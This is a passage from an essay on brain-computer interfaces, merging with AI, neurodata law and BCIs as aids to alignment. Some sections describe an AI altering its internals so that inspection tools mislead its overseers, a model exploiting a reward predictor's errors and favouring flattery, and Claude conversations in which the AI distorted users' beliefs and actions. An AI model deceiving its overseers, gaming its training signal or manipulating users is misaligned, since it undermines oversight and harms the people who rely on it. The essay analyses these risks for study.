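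At worst, the patient used her brain stimulator all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She tampered with the device to make it stronger and got a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, according to a passage from the case report in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She sometimes begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that deep brain stimulation can be addictive.

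The woman could still object to what she was doing on the days when she begged for help. A 33-year-old German man's case was less clear. Doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked the man to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

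At one volt, the man's happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At five, he said the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on three volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day, he felt fine but asked for a higher setting because he thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, and Synofzik refused.

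It isn't obvious that Synofzik was right. Most people would like to be a little happier, and the patient knew his own moods better than anyone. But his brain was already being stimulated when he made the request, and nobody could say whether he would have made it without the stimulation.

#### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., whose new desire to listen to Johnny Cash caused him no conflict. He had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, and stimulation of the nucleus accumbens reduced it from extremely severe to mild. He felt confident and calm, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

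Mr. B. had never cared much about music, though for decades he had liked the Rolling Stones best. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Cash, and for years he never tired of his music. But whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and played his old favorites again.

Nobody designed Mr. B.'s stimulator to change his taste in music, and the change did him no harm. But Frankfurt's test would not have detected a problem if there had been one, because Mr. B. loved Johnny Cash and was glad that he did. If a device made someone want to leave every decision to an AI, and also made them glad to want this, they would pass the same test.

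*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) discusses Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope's form of this objection, which is that people can't find out which desires are really theirs by reflecting on them unless they first know that the reflection is really theirs. Pugh and colleagues suggest that patients consider the changes in themselves over time, both with the stimulation on and with it off. They also think that a person's true self consists of values that fit with one another and with the person's rational beliefs. On this view, a sudden new desire that conflicts with everything else someone cares about should arouse suspicion.

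This seems a sensible test for a device that people can switch off. For Mr. B., it would give different results about music depending on whether the device was on, but he would probably prefer the milder disorder in either state. The test is harder to use when the person is ill without the device. Someone with severe depression, for example, may not judge more freely when the stimulation is off. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) discusses stimulation's potential to restore such patients' freedom of will.

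An implant could make premise 5 either more or less true. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, point out that stimulation might work by changing a patient's desires, self-control or emotions, and that which of these it changes matters for autonomy. A device that only improved self-control could help people do what they already thought best, while one that changed their desires might also change what they thought best.

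These cases are unusual. Pugh and colleagues write that most people who receive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease do well, and that radical changes of personality are comparatively rare. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) describes a dispute over whether stimulation really changes personality and, if so, whether that matters. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a review of studies of Parkinson's patients, lists mania and hypersexuality among the most common psychiatric problems after the operation, but also mentions evidence that some patients control their impulses better. The cases show that a fairly crude electrical current can change what people want, but not how often a more precise device would do so.

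### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Ordinary conversation with AI can also influence what people believe and want. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They use "values" to mean principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences, so their definition is close to the second account of interests. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or live by their values.

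To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models do most of the reading. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level. Since a conversation rarely reveals someone's deepest values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm that a user was the target of a conspiracy, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship and tell the user to wait three or four hours before sending the next one.

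Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs were rare, at about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was less common, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The risk was greatest when people were deciding how to live, which is also when a merged AI would matter most.

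The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell it.

#### How users rated the conversations

In a separate part of the study, the researchers analyzed more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, so people seemed to like them, at least at the time.

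Where disempowerment had actually occurred, the ratings depended on its form. Users who had acted against their own values gave much lower ratings than average. Many had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average, and most of them went on believing, even though some had lost money or ended relationships as a result.

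The ratings are weak evidence about people in general, because those who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. A thumbs up also applies to the whole conversation, and doesn't show that the user would have disliked a more careful answer. The prevalence of disempowerment potential rose over the year the ratings covered, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or their willingness to confide in it had changed. The models are also now a year old.

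Still, it makes sense that people would object to a bad message and not to a false belief. Someone whose message starts a fight finds out that it was a mistake, while someone who wrongly believes that their colleagues are spying on them feels that they have finally understood what is going on.

This is a problem for companies that use ratings to train AI. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic model trained to predict which answers people would prefer and meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used it to choose among Claude's answers to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing more selectively did not much change how common such replies were. An AI that learned directly from its user's satisfaction might do worse.

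### When people correct their own mistakes

Advocates of merging can replace premise 5 with the weaker claim that people mostly notice when they are harming themselves, and then stop. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody cares more about a person's well-being than that person does, or knows more about their feelings and circumstances. Altman noticed what the internet was doing to him and cut back, and many smokers eventually quit.

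*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that people can learn from one another. If AI exploits some people's psychological weaknesses, they will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose better products flourish. Others, including the next generation, will then copy those who flourish. Something like this has happened with smoking in many countries, although it took decades and also needed laws and taxes.

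This is the strongest defense of premise 5, and it is probably true of ordinary life. It doesn't cover harm to other people, since a successful fraudster has nothing to correct. Even for harm to oneself, it holds only when people get feedback, can stop, and have judgment that the harm hasn't altered.

Feedback means that people find out they are being harmed while they can still do something about it. The Claude users who regretted their messages got this feedback within minutes, but most of those who adopted false beliefs apparently never did. The same Alignment Forum notes describe a future in which feedback fails for a whole society. In that future, people prefer AI that plays down the risks and see warnings from everyone else as attacks on their status.

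Someone may know that they are harming themselves and be unable to stop, like the woman with the electrode in her thalamus. The two firms were stuck for a different reason. Each could see that both would be better off with human review, but would lose by restoring it alone.

Judgment is the hardest of the three to check. If a device makes people more satisfied with whatever it does, their satisfaction is no longer evidence that it is good for them. Comparing how they feel with the device on and off can help, but only if they can manage without it long enough to think.

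A phone generally meets these conditions better than a deep merger would. People can put a phone in a drawer for a week and see whether they feel better. An AI that handled much of someone's memory and attention would provide much of their evidence about whether it was harming them. Stopping could require brain surgery, and it could feel like losing part of oneself, as it did for Rita Leggett. If the device could alter brain activity, it might also change how the person felt about stopping.

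Other people can help when someone's own judgment fails. Nautilus reports that the woman with the thalamic electrode finally sought treatment because her family pressed her to. The German patient stayed at three volts because Synofzik said no. An AI could sometimes do this too, by questioning a plan or refusing to carry it out, but only if it would go against what its user wanted at the time.

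## Who controls the link to the brain

Musk's distribution argument relies on billions of people merged with AI to keep one another in check, even if they are not wise or kind. It assumes that each person would control their own AI. But an implant linked to an AI depends on a company's models, servers and updates, and whoever controls these could affect every user at once.

### Billions of users and a few suppliers

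People can check one another only if their AI systems don't all fail at the same time. Suppose a million people have AI extensions, and each extension has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault each year. On average, 10,000 people a year will have a faulty one, however many companies supply them. But if only a few companies supply them, far more extensions can fail at the same time.

| Who supplies the AI | Chance that at least a quarter are faulty at once | Chance that all are faulty at once |
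|---|---|---|
| A separate source for each person | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Four companies with 250,000 users each | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One company | 1% | 1% |

If everyone's AI came from a separate source, about 990,000 people with sound AI could deal with the 10,000 faulty systems, much as Musk imagined. With a single supplier, every system would be sound in 99 years out of 100 and faulty in the remaining year. Having four suppliers would make a partial failure more likely but a total failure much less likely. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it depends on the companies' faults being unrelated, and AI companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text.

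A deliberate change to the link would spread just as a fault does. Musk compares merging with AI to gaining Superman's powers, which are dangerous if only one person has them but not if everyone does. A company that supplied everyone's powers could upgrade its own first or take away a customer's, so it would have an advantage over everyone else.

The companies building brain links have close ties to the companies building AI. Musk heads both Neuralink and the company that develops Grok. OpenAI has invested in Altman's Merge Labs. Meta, which has its own AI agent, is exploring ways to bring brain data into its smart glasses, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026). A U.S. Senate bill, the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), warns that the risk of manipulation increases when companies combine neurotechnology,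 AI, wearables and online platforms.

Switching to a competitor would be much harder with an implant than with a chatbot. The user could change AI models only if the implant's maker allowed it, and changing implants would require another operation.

Power would be spread more widely if people ran their own AI. Some companies publish models that anyone can download, and the companies can't alter or withdraw downloaded copies. This may be the most promising form of Musk's idea, and it requires no implant. But the most capable models need expensive hardware, and a person with a thousand times more money can run roughly a thousand times more copies, so people with the same link to the brain could still have very different amounts of computing power.

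Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, finds some reassurance in equality. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that when every profession is open to everyone, people's hopes grow but each person is weak. AI that gives everybody the equivalent of a large staff might likewise leave nobody especially powerful.

This seems plausible for careers and business, but less so for violence, where attack can be much easier than defense. If one person in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Having AI as good as the attacker's would do little to help the victims of an engineered virus.

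### What happened to Second Sight's customers

Second Sight, a small Californian company, made a retinal implant called the Argus II for people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensitive cells. The implant's 60 electrodes sat on the retina and stimulated the remaining cells. European regulators approved it in 2011 and the FDA in 2013 (Powell and Zhou, 2026, *Brain-computer interface commercialization*). Users saw only simple shapes in black and white, but one user could make out a singer on a stage and the stripes of a crosswalk.

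Second Sight had hoped to reach 2,000 patients with its Argus II implant within five years of approval. After nearly a decade, only about 350 people had one. Sales had brought in around $32 million, compared with nearly $300 million in investment and grants. Surgery and rehabilitation added about $350,000 to the price of each device, and few surgeons knew the procedure. The company began phasing out the implant in 2019 and stopped all technical support in 2020.

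An implant can work for years without support, but eventually something breaks. Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell was changing trains in a New York subway station when she heard three beeps and her Argus II switched off. She lost the patches of light and dark that it had let her see for four years. Any device can fail like this, but the philosopher Anders Sandberg explains in *Your eyes will be discontinued* that users could not get broken devices replaced after Second Sight withdrew. Some doctors were also wary of giving users an MRI scan because of the implant.

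Akodad, Haon and colleagues (2026) report in *Orphan medical devices* that users had no assured support between 2020 and 2023 and have had limited support since. The company later merged with another business, and its implant work continues under the name Cortigent, which is testing a device that stimulates the visual cortex.

Second Sight was losing money, and no rule obliged anyone to keep its implants working, so its customers could be harmed without anyone at the company intending it. Akodad and colleagues therefore want compulsory "exit insurance", which would pay for patients' continued access to a device if its maker left the market.

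Sandberg points out that telling a bankrupt company it has a moral duty to its patients is useless, because the company can't fulfill it. He would rather have manufacturers publish their technical information and use open standards, so that others could take over repairs. He admits that maintaining a complex device might still cost more than patients could afford.

Doctors have only recently agreed on what counts as abandoning a patient with a neurological implant. According to the *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, a group led by the neurologist Michael Okun searched 734 articles and found only seven that dealt with the problem. The group's definition includes failing to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the device's labeled lifetime ends.

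An advocate of merging could fairly reply that a billion customers would be much harder to abandon than 350. If a company that large were about to fail, governments would probably rescue it, as they have rescued banks. But the company would have a strong bargaining position, because governments couldn't let it fail and its customers couldn't leave. It could raise its prices or change what its AI recommends, and most users would have to put up with it.

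### Why changing the brain is more dangerous than reading it

A device with read access can reveal what someone wants, fears or is about to say. An AI or an intruder could use this information to blackmail them or to choose more persuasive arguments. But the arguments would still have to reach the person through their eyes or ears, and the person could think them over, ask a friend or refuse to listen.

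Write access could remove that protection, because it acts on the same brain a person uses to think things over. A buyer can remember a salesman's pitch and regret the purchase, but would have no pitch to remember if an implant had made the car seem slightly more attractive. As the case of Mr. B. and Johnny Cash showed, a person can also be happy with a desire that came from an electrode.

Reading and stimulating the brain are most powerful together, since a device that could do both could measure the effect of each stimulation and adjust. For now, reading is the more practical worry, because stimulation is still far too crude to create a particular belief.

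Security researchers have found weaknesses in medical implants. In 2008, a team of American computer scientists and doctors showed in a laboratory that an outsider could obtain patient data from a common heart defibrillator and change its settings. In 2017, the FDA told about 465,000 Americans with pacemakers that their devices needed a software update to fix a security flaw. The agency knew of no patients harmed by the flaw.

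Brain devices have similar problems. Researchers reported in 2012 that software running with a cheap brain-wave headset could guess private facts about the wearer, such as their month of birth, somewhat better than chance. In 2016, Laurie Pycroft and colleagues at Oxford used the word "brainjacking" for the unauthorized control of a brain implant. They warned that an intruder might be able to cause pain, impair movement or alter a patient's mood or self-control. No such attack on a patient has come to light.

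The systems used to manage a brain implant may be easier to attack than the implant itself. In 2018, researchers from Oxford and the security company Kaspersky found a serious flaw in an online system that surgical teams used to manage brain stimulators. A link to an AI would need a permanent connection to such systems, which would give intruders more ways in.

Passwords and encryption keep outsiders away, but they would not stop an AI that people had deliberately connected to their brains, which is the case that matters most for AI risk. If that AI had aims of its own, it could use its access to pursue them. Manufacturers could reduce this danger by building in limits on stimulation that no software update could change, and an off switch that the user could work by hand. Both would also restrict what a merged AI could do for its user.

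### Whether implants could make a dictatorship permanent

A 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that BCIs could make a permanent totalitarian state more likely. It treated such a state as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's potential, even if nobody dies.

Dictators today can see what people say and do, but careful opponents hide what they think. If a regime could read its citizens' brains, it could find these opponents, including those in the ruling party, before they acted. The second step of the argument is that a regime that could also alter brains could change these opponents. It might punish disloyal thoughts with pain, or make citizens feel affection for the state and stop them from feeling angry with it.

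The third step is that such a regime would no longer collapse for the usual reasons. Citizens would not revolt, officials would not plot against it, and nobody would envy people in freer countries. Nuclear weapons would deter foreign armies. Free countries could still become dictatorships, as they sometimes do now, but they could never recover.

Suppose that each free country has a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any century, and each dictatorship has a 30% chance of becoming free. In the long run, about three-quarters of countries would be free at any time. If implants made it impossible for a dictatorship to become free and nothing else changed, half of the free countries would become dictatorships in less than 700 years, and eventually all of them would.

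The post gave rough probabilities for the next 100 years, one set meant to be cautious and the other less so.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable BCIs become widespread | 70% | 85% |
| Some government uses them to control its people | 30% | 70% |
| Such regimes take over worldwide | 5% | 10% |
| Their control reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| They last indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
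| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

For comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan had put the chance of lasting global totalitarianism at 5% over the next 1,000 years, or roughly 0.5% a century. All these numbers are guesses, and an error in any of them changes the result proportionally. If the chance of suitable BCIs were 7% instead of 70%, the cautious total would fall below 0.1%.

#### Doubts about reading and changing minds

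A commenter who had studied the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought 70% was too high. Low-level vision works similarly in all people, but each brain develops its own way of representing complex thoughts. Today's speech decoders also learn from users who cooperate by attempting known words, and a dissident would have no reason to cooperate.

Even a very good detector would accuse mostly innocent people, because real conspirators are rare. Suppose one citizen in 1,000 is plotting against the regime, and the detector correctly identifies 99% of plotters and 99% of loyal citizens. Among a million citizens, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 plotters but also accuse 9,990 loyal people, so about ten out of every eleven people it accused would be innocent. A democracy could not use such a device in court, but a dictator might be less troubled by the errors, since fear of the detector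 could keep people obedient even if it was inaccurate.

A regime could punish people for disloyal thoughts using only crude brain stimulation, but it would first have to recognize those thoughts. Another commenter suggested that people might learn to think forbidden things in ways that escaped punishment. The regime could then update its detector, and it is unclear who would win.

Another difficulty is that the argument seems to need cheap implants in a large part of the population. But a third commenter observed that revolts against dictators hardly ever succeed unless part of the elite changes sides. If so, a regime might get most of the benefit by implanting devices in only a few thousand officers and officials.

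The regime would not have to force implants on a population that had already merged with AI. The post includes cases where a government takes over implants that people chose to have, and it describes how a country could get there one reasonable step at a time, first by treating Parkinson's disease, then Alzheimer's, then by helping workers compete. Under Musk's proposal, protection from AI would be another reason to get an implant.

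#### Doubts about permanence

A regime could still end even if its citizens were loyal. Dictators die, and their successors may want something else. A famine or nuclear war could destroy the state that maintains the implants. The people who control the devices would also need watching, and someone would have to control the watchers' own devices.

Free countries could also use the technology to defend themselves. The Future of Humanity Institute commenter suggested that security forces might swear to uphold the constitution and have their sincerity checked with a brain interface. Many people might not want to live in a democracy that scanned its soldiers' brains, however.

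Timing seems to me the most serious weakness. The same commenter expected human-level general AI to arrive before reliable mind reading and control, because experiments on living brains are slow and difficult. A dictator with very capable AI could use it to watch what everyone says and does, and replace disloyal soldiers and officials with machines. Even without implants, that regime might be just as hard to overthrow. BCIs would then add to a danger that AI had already created, and the post's estimates would overstate how much the danger depends on them.

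The argument still counts against merging as a safety measure. The benefits of merging are uncertain, and if a bad government controlled the link, people would lose the one place where they can now disagree in private, their own minds.

### What the law protects

In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and directs lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it.

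The first major case under it concerned a consumer brain-wave headset that Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator, bought from the Californian company Emotiv. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, describes the dispute in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Girardi's free license didn't give him access to his own recordings. Emotiv kept them in its cloud, even if he deleted his account, and its privacy policy allowed it to share them for purposes he had never specifically approved.

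In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional rights and ordered it to delete his data. It was the first such ruling against a consumer neurotechnology company. The case matters for merging because the court ruled for Girardi even though he had accepted the privacy policy. But he had to sue to get this result, which would probably be harder for most customers than for a former senator.

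UNESCO adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns against monitoring employees' productivity through their brains, and advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people except for treatment. UNESCO recommendations are not binding, so governments that ignore the standard face no penalty.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that use brain data unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, and it can't regulate medical devices, which are the FDA's responsibility (Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*).

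The Senate bill that warns about corporate concentration would give the FTC a year to study brain data and recommend rules, including ways to secure long-term support for BCI users. It would not regulate companies directly, but federal agencies would later have to follow binding guidance on the neurotechnology they buy and use. Modern Action's *Officially* lists the bill as in committee with no vote scheduled. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though its prospects may then improve. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Chuck Schumer, will lead the Senate's new Democratic majority.

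States have gone further. By August 2026, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont all protected brain data to some extent, though some of their laws leave large gaps. Colorado's law covers data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. It might therefore not cover a company that used brain data only to work out a customer's mood. An Illinois bill would let people sue over the misuse of their brain data, but it had not become law by August (Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy*).

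#### Employers and advertisers

Employers already use brain sensors. Hitachi's SmartCap headbands monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners, and a Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home because of warnings from sensors in their hats. Emotiv told reporters that Dell had experimented with using brain data to schedule employees' breaks. Emotiv says it opposes covert or coercive surveillance.

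Starting January 1, 2027, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30 will prohibit employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law exempts tools that ensure safety, which is the usual reason for monitoring a driver's brain. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, so a single fine might be too small to matter to a large employer.

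Selling brain data is a separate problem. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for regulation, found that two-thirds of the companies it surveyed allowed themselves to share users' data with third parties. In August 2026, California lawmakers were considering a ban on selling brain data. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers, told Jefferson Public Radio that a ban could determine the business model of small companies. It would make no difference to a company as large as Meta, which could keep the data and use it for its own personalized advertising.

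Most of these laws deal with information that leaves the brain and much less with signals that go in, which would matter more if an AI tried to influence someone. The FDA reviews stimulators, but it asks whether a device is safe and effective for its stated use. A stimulator might pass that test even if its AI nudged a healthy user toward the AI owner's products. The Senate bill's proposed study would cover devices that stimulate or alter the nervous system and consider which uses to prohibit even with the user's consent.

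### Leaving the choice to individuals

Ball thinks governments should mostly stay out of the decision to merge. In Hyperdimensional, he calls it "an intensely personal matter" and trusts people collectively to decide well. He asks whether an AI in direct contact with someone's brain would still seem like an airplane, which governments routinely regulate, or more like writing and thought, which free countries mostly leave alone. He also argues that heavily regulated parts of society offer people the fewest options, and he hopes people will merge in many different ways.

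The totalitarianism argument partly supports this position. A government that could decide which AI systems may connect to people's brains, and what those systems may do there, would have much of the power feared in that argument. A dictator would find it harder to take over many competing devices controlled by their owners than one officially approved model.

Ball accepts basic product safety laws and wants stronger protection for personal data, including data about what goes on in someone's mind. He asks what police should need before they can demand such data, and whether courts should admit it as evidence. He also wants people to have robust property rights over their computing tools. Property rights would help with the problem that Second Sight's customers faced if those rights let owners repair an implant and choose its software.

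Leaving the choice to individuals works less well when there are few suppliers and dropping one requires surgery. Girardi freely chose to buy a headset, but Emotiv still kept his recordings from him. One person's choice also affects other people. If half the lawyers in a city could work twice as fast with an implant, the rest would be free to refuse one, but many would lose their clients.

Ball worries about this more than anything else in his proposal. He wants people to be able to opt out for medical, religious, family or other personal reasons. He doubts that markets alone will let them, because people who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He concludes that government will probably have to protect the people who refuse, but he is not sure it can.

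A law could easily forbid employers to require implants. Helping someone who loses customers to a rival with an implant would be much harder, and might mean reserving some work for unmerged people or paying them an income. People who wanted to opt out after merging would also need someone to remove the implant, pay for the operation and help them relearn whatever it had been doing for them.

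## Brain interfaces as a help to AI safety without merger

Brain interfaces might reduce AI risk even if nobody merges with AI. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three ways they could matter. Enhancement would make people more intelligent, merger would join them to AI, and aid to alignment would give researchers better information about what people think and want.

When brain interfaces are used to enhance people or aid alignment, the AI stays a separate system, so nobody has to work out whose will a merged being has. Aiding alignment also requires only reading data from the brain. According to Long, existing head-worn devices might be good enough for this, though he wasn't sure.

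### Enhancing the people who oversee AI

Overseeing an AI agent involves a lot of reading and remembering. An agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, and a step that looks harmless may be dangerous because of something the agent did much earlier. A reviewer who has forgotten that the agent obtained a password in step 12 might approve step 240, which uses it.

niplav lists several ways in which BCIs could help. They might improve long-term memory, or let people hold about 11 items in mind at once instead of about seven. Reviewers could look up facts in the middle of a conversation, or send a colleague their whole mental model of a problem instead of explaining it. They might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice if it was hiding something. Much of this would require write access far beyond anything that exists.

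Reading faster helps only if what the reviewer sees is accurate. niplav points out that an AI that understood human psychology and the tools used to inspect it could alter its own workings to make those tools misleading. The tools might falsely show, for example, that the AI was suffering because it was not free to interact with the world. A reviewer with an excellent memory could still be deceived.

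The same implants would also help the people who build more capable AI. Suppose dangerous AI is six years away and a solution to alignment is ten years away. If implants doubled everyone's working speed, dangerous AI would arrive in three years and the solution in five, which is still too late.

Enhancement could favor safety if building AI depends less on human thought than alignment research does. Suppose alignment would take ten years of thinking, while dangerous AI would take six years, three of them spent constructing data centers, which cleverer researchers can't speed up. If implants doubled the speed of thinking, AI would take four and a half years and alignment five. If they tripled it, AI would take four years and alignment about three years and four months. With these invented numbers, only a large gain would let alignment finish first, and even a large gain would lose its value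 as AI improved.

niplav considers two other ways in which enhancement might favor safety. One is that a company with a strong lead could supply implants only to people working on alignment. This looks unlikely, given Neuralink's ties to the company behind Grok. The other is that implants could make people wiser as well as more intelligent. By niplav's account, most people who build advanced AI are already very intelligent, and this has not stopped them from doing something that may endanger everyone.

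#### Halting AI first

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, call for an international halt to AI development. Under the halt, nobody could run more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. People could then work on raising human intelligence, in the hope that smarter researchers could solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares look mainly to biotechnology for this, and their plan doesn't require linking a brain to an AI.

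A halt would deal with both problems of enhancement. AI would not keep improving while people caught up, and smarter engineers could not legally use their new abilities to build it. But the halt might have to last for decades. If people raised intelligence by selecting embryos or editing their genes, the children would need about 25 years to become researchers. And if the world could enforce a halt that long, most of the safety would come from the halt rather than from enhancement.

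Unless AI development halts, brain interfaces can help only if they arrive soon enough. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists brain implants among several ways to produce superhuman intelligence modeled on the human brain, and argues that such intelligence would avoid the alignment problem if it came before human-level general AI. A commenter replied that neither mind uploading nor implants good enough to extend the brain were likely to come first.

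### Brain signals as training feedback

Using brain interfaces to help align AI would build on the way companies already teach AI what people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these judgments. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

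In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes recording raters' brain activity while they rate. Raters could wear an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, or lie in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow and oxygen. fMRI shows more precisely where the brain is active, but responds slowly. Donoso, who works at a Swiss neurotechnology company, thinks EEG would add little to the cost of a rating session. However, raters would be giving a company recordings of their brain activity, which would put their privacy at risk.

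In simplified form, training would try to maximize this score:

score = *r* + *αB* − *βD*

Here *r* is the score from the reward model, and *B* is a number calculated from brain activity related to how much the rater values the answer. *D* measures how much the AI differs from an earlier version, and subtracting it penalizes large changes. Researchers choose the weights *α* and *β*. If *α* is zero, the method is ordinary RLHF.

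Suppose raters give a blunt, correct answer 7 points and a flattering one 8. Their brain signals are +1 for the blunt answer and −1 for the flattering one, perhaps because they sensed the flattery. If we leave out *D*, the blunt answer wins 8 to 7 when *α* is 1, but the flattering answer wins 7.75 to 7.25 when *α* is 0.25. So someone has to decide how much weight to give the brain signals relative to the raters' stated opinions.

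During training, an AI produces far more answers than people can look at, so another model would have to predict *B* for the answers nobody had seen. The AI might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

#### What the signals might add

Donoso suggests that brain signals of confidence could help give firm judgments more weight than guesses. Signs of effort could identify questions that people find difficult or ambiguous, and a drop in attention might mark a rating that someone gave while distracted. Brain signals might also reveal disapproval that a rater doesn't express, out of politeness or because they can't say what is wrong. A single number can't show that a rater found an answer funny, slightly cruel and mostly true.

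Researchers would first have to learn what the brain signals mean, usually by asking people. A decoder trained to predict people's ratings will at best recover those ratings. To detect unspoken disapproval, researchers would have to train it on other evidence, such as what raters admit later in private.

Someone's reaction in the first second or two may also be a poor guide to what they really think. A heavy drinker may recoil from an AI's advice to cut down and be grateful for it a month later. Brain signals could therefore be better evidence of what people want in the moment than of what they would want on reflection. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices, and an AI that learned from even quicker reactions might also please people in ways that carry this risk.

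Sometimes the first reaction is the better one, as when a customer feels uneasy about a sales pitch and then talks themselves out of the unease. If a rater's brain signal and rating disagree, it may be best to ask the rater to look again, without assuming that either is right.

### What researchers have tried

Researchers have been training language models on brain data for years. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) reports that further training on brain recordings helped the early model BERT predict activity in the brain's language areas, though matching the brain better does not necessarily make a model safer.

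Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) studied a question closer to safety in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They trained BERT and two similar models on fMRI scans of people reasoning about moral questions, on data about people's moral judgments, or on both. The training did not significantly improve the match between the models' internal activity and the scans.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that that experiment may have used too little brain data. Their roadmap evaluates eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, from simulating brains to using neuroscientists' methods to look inside AI models. When they wrote it, they had not yet seen a clear demonstration that training on brain data helps in a way directly relevant to AI safety.

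They still think the idea is promising, because behavior shows what people decide but not always how. An AI can learn to give the same answers as people through a shortcut, and then fail badly in an unfamiliar situation. Brain data might teach it more of the process behind the answers. In one experiment they describe, speech models trained on fMRI scans of people listening to stories got better at tasks that require understanding meaning.

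Mineault and colleagues also acknowledge that humans are an odd model for safety, since people wage war, favor their own groups and are easily manipulated. They propose copying only selected features of the brain. That requires knowing which features make people cooperative and which make them dangerous.

#### When brain data would be worth its cost

Mineault and colleagues think brain data would be worth collecting when behavior can't reveal what researchers want to know, or when brain data provides more information per dollar than behavioral data.

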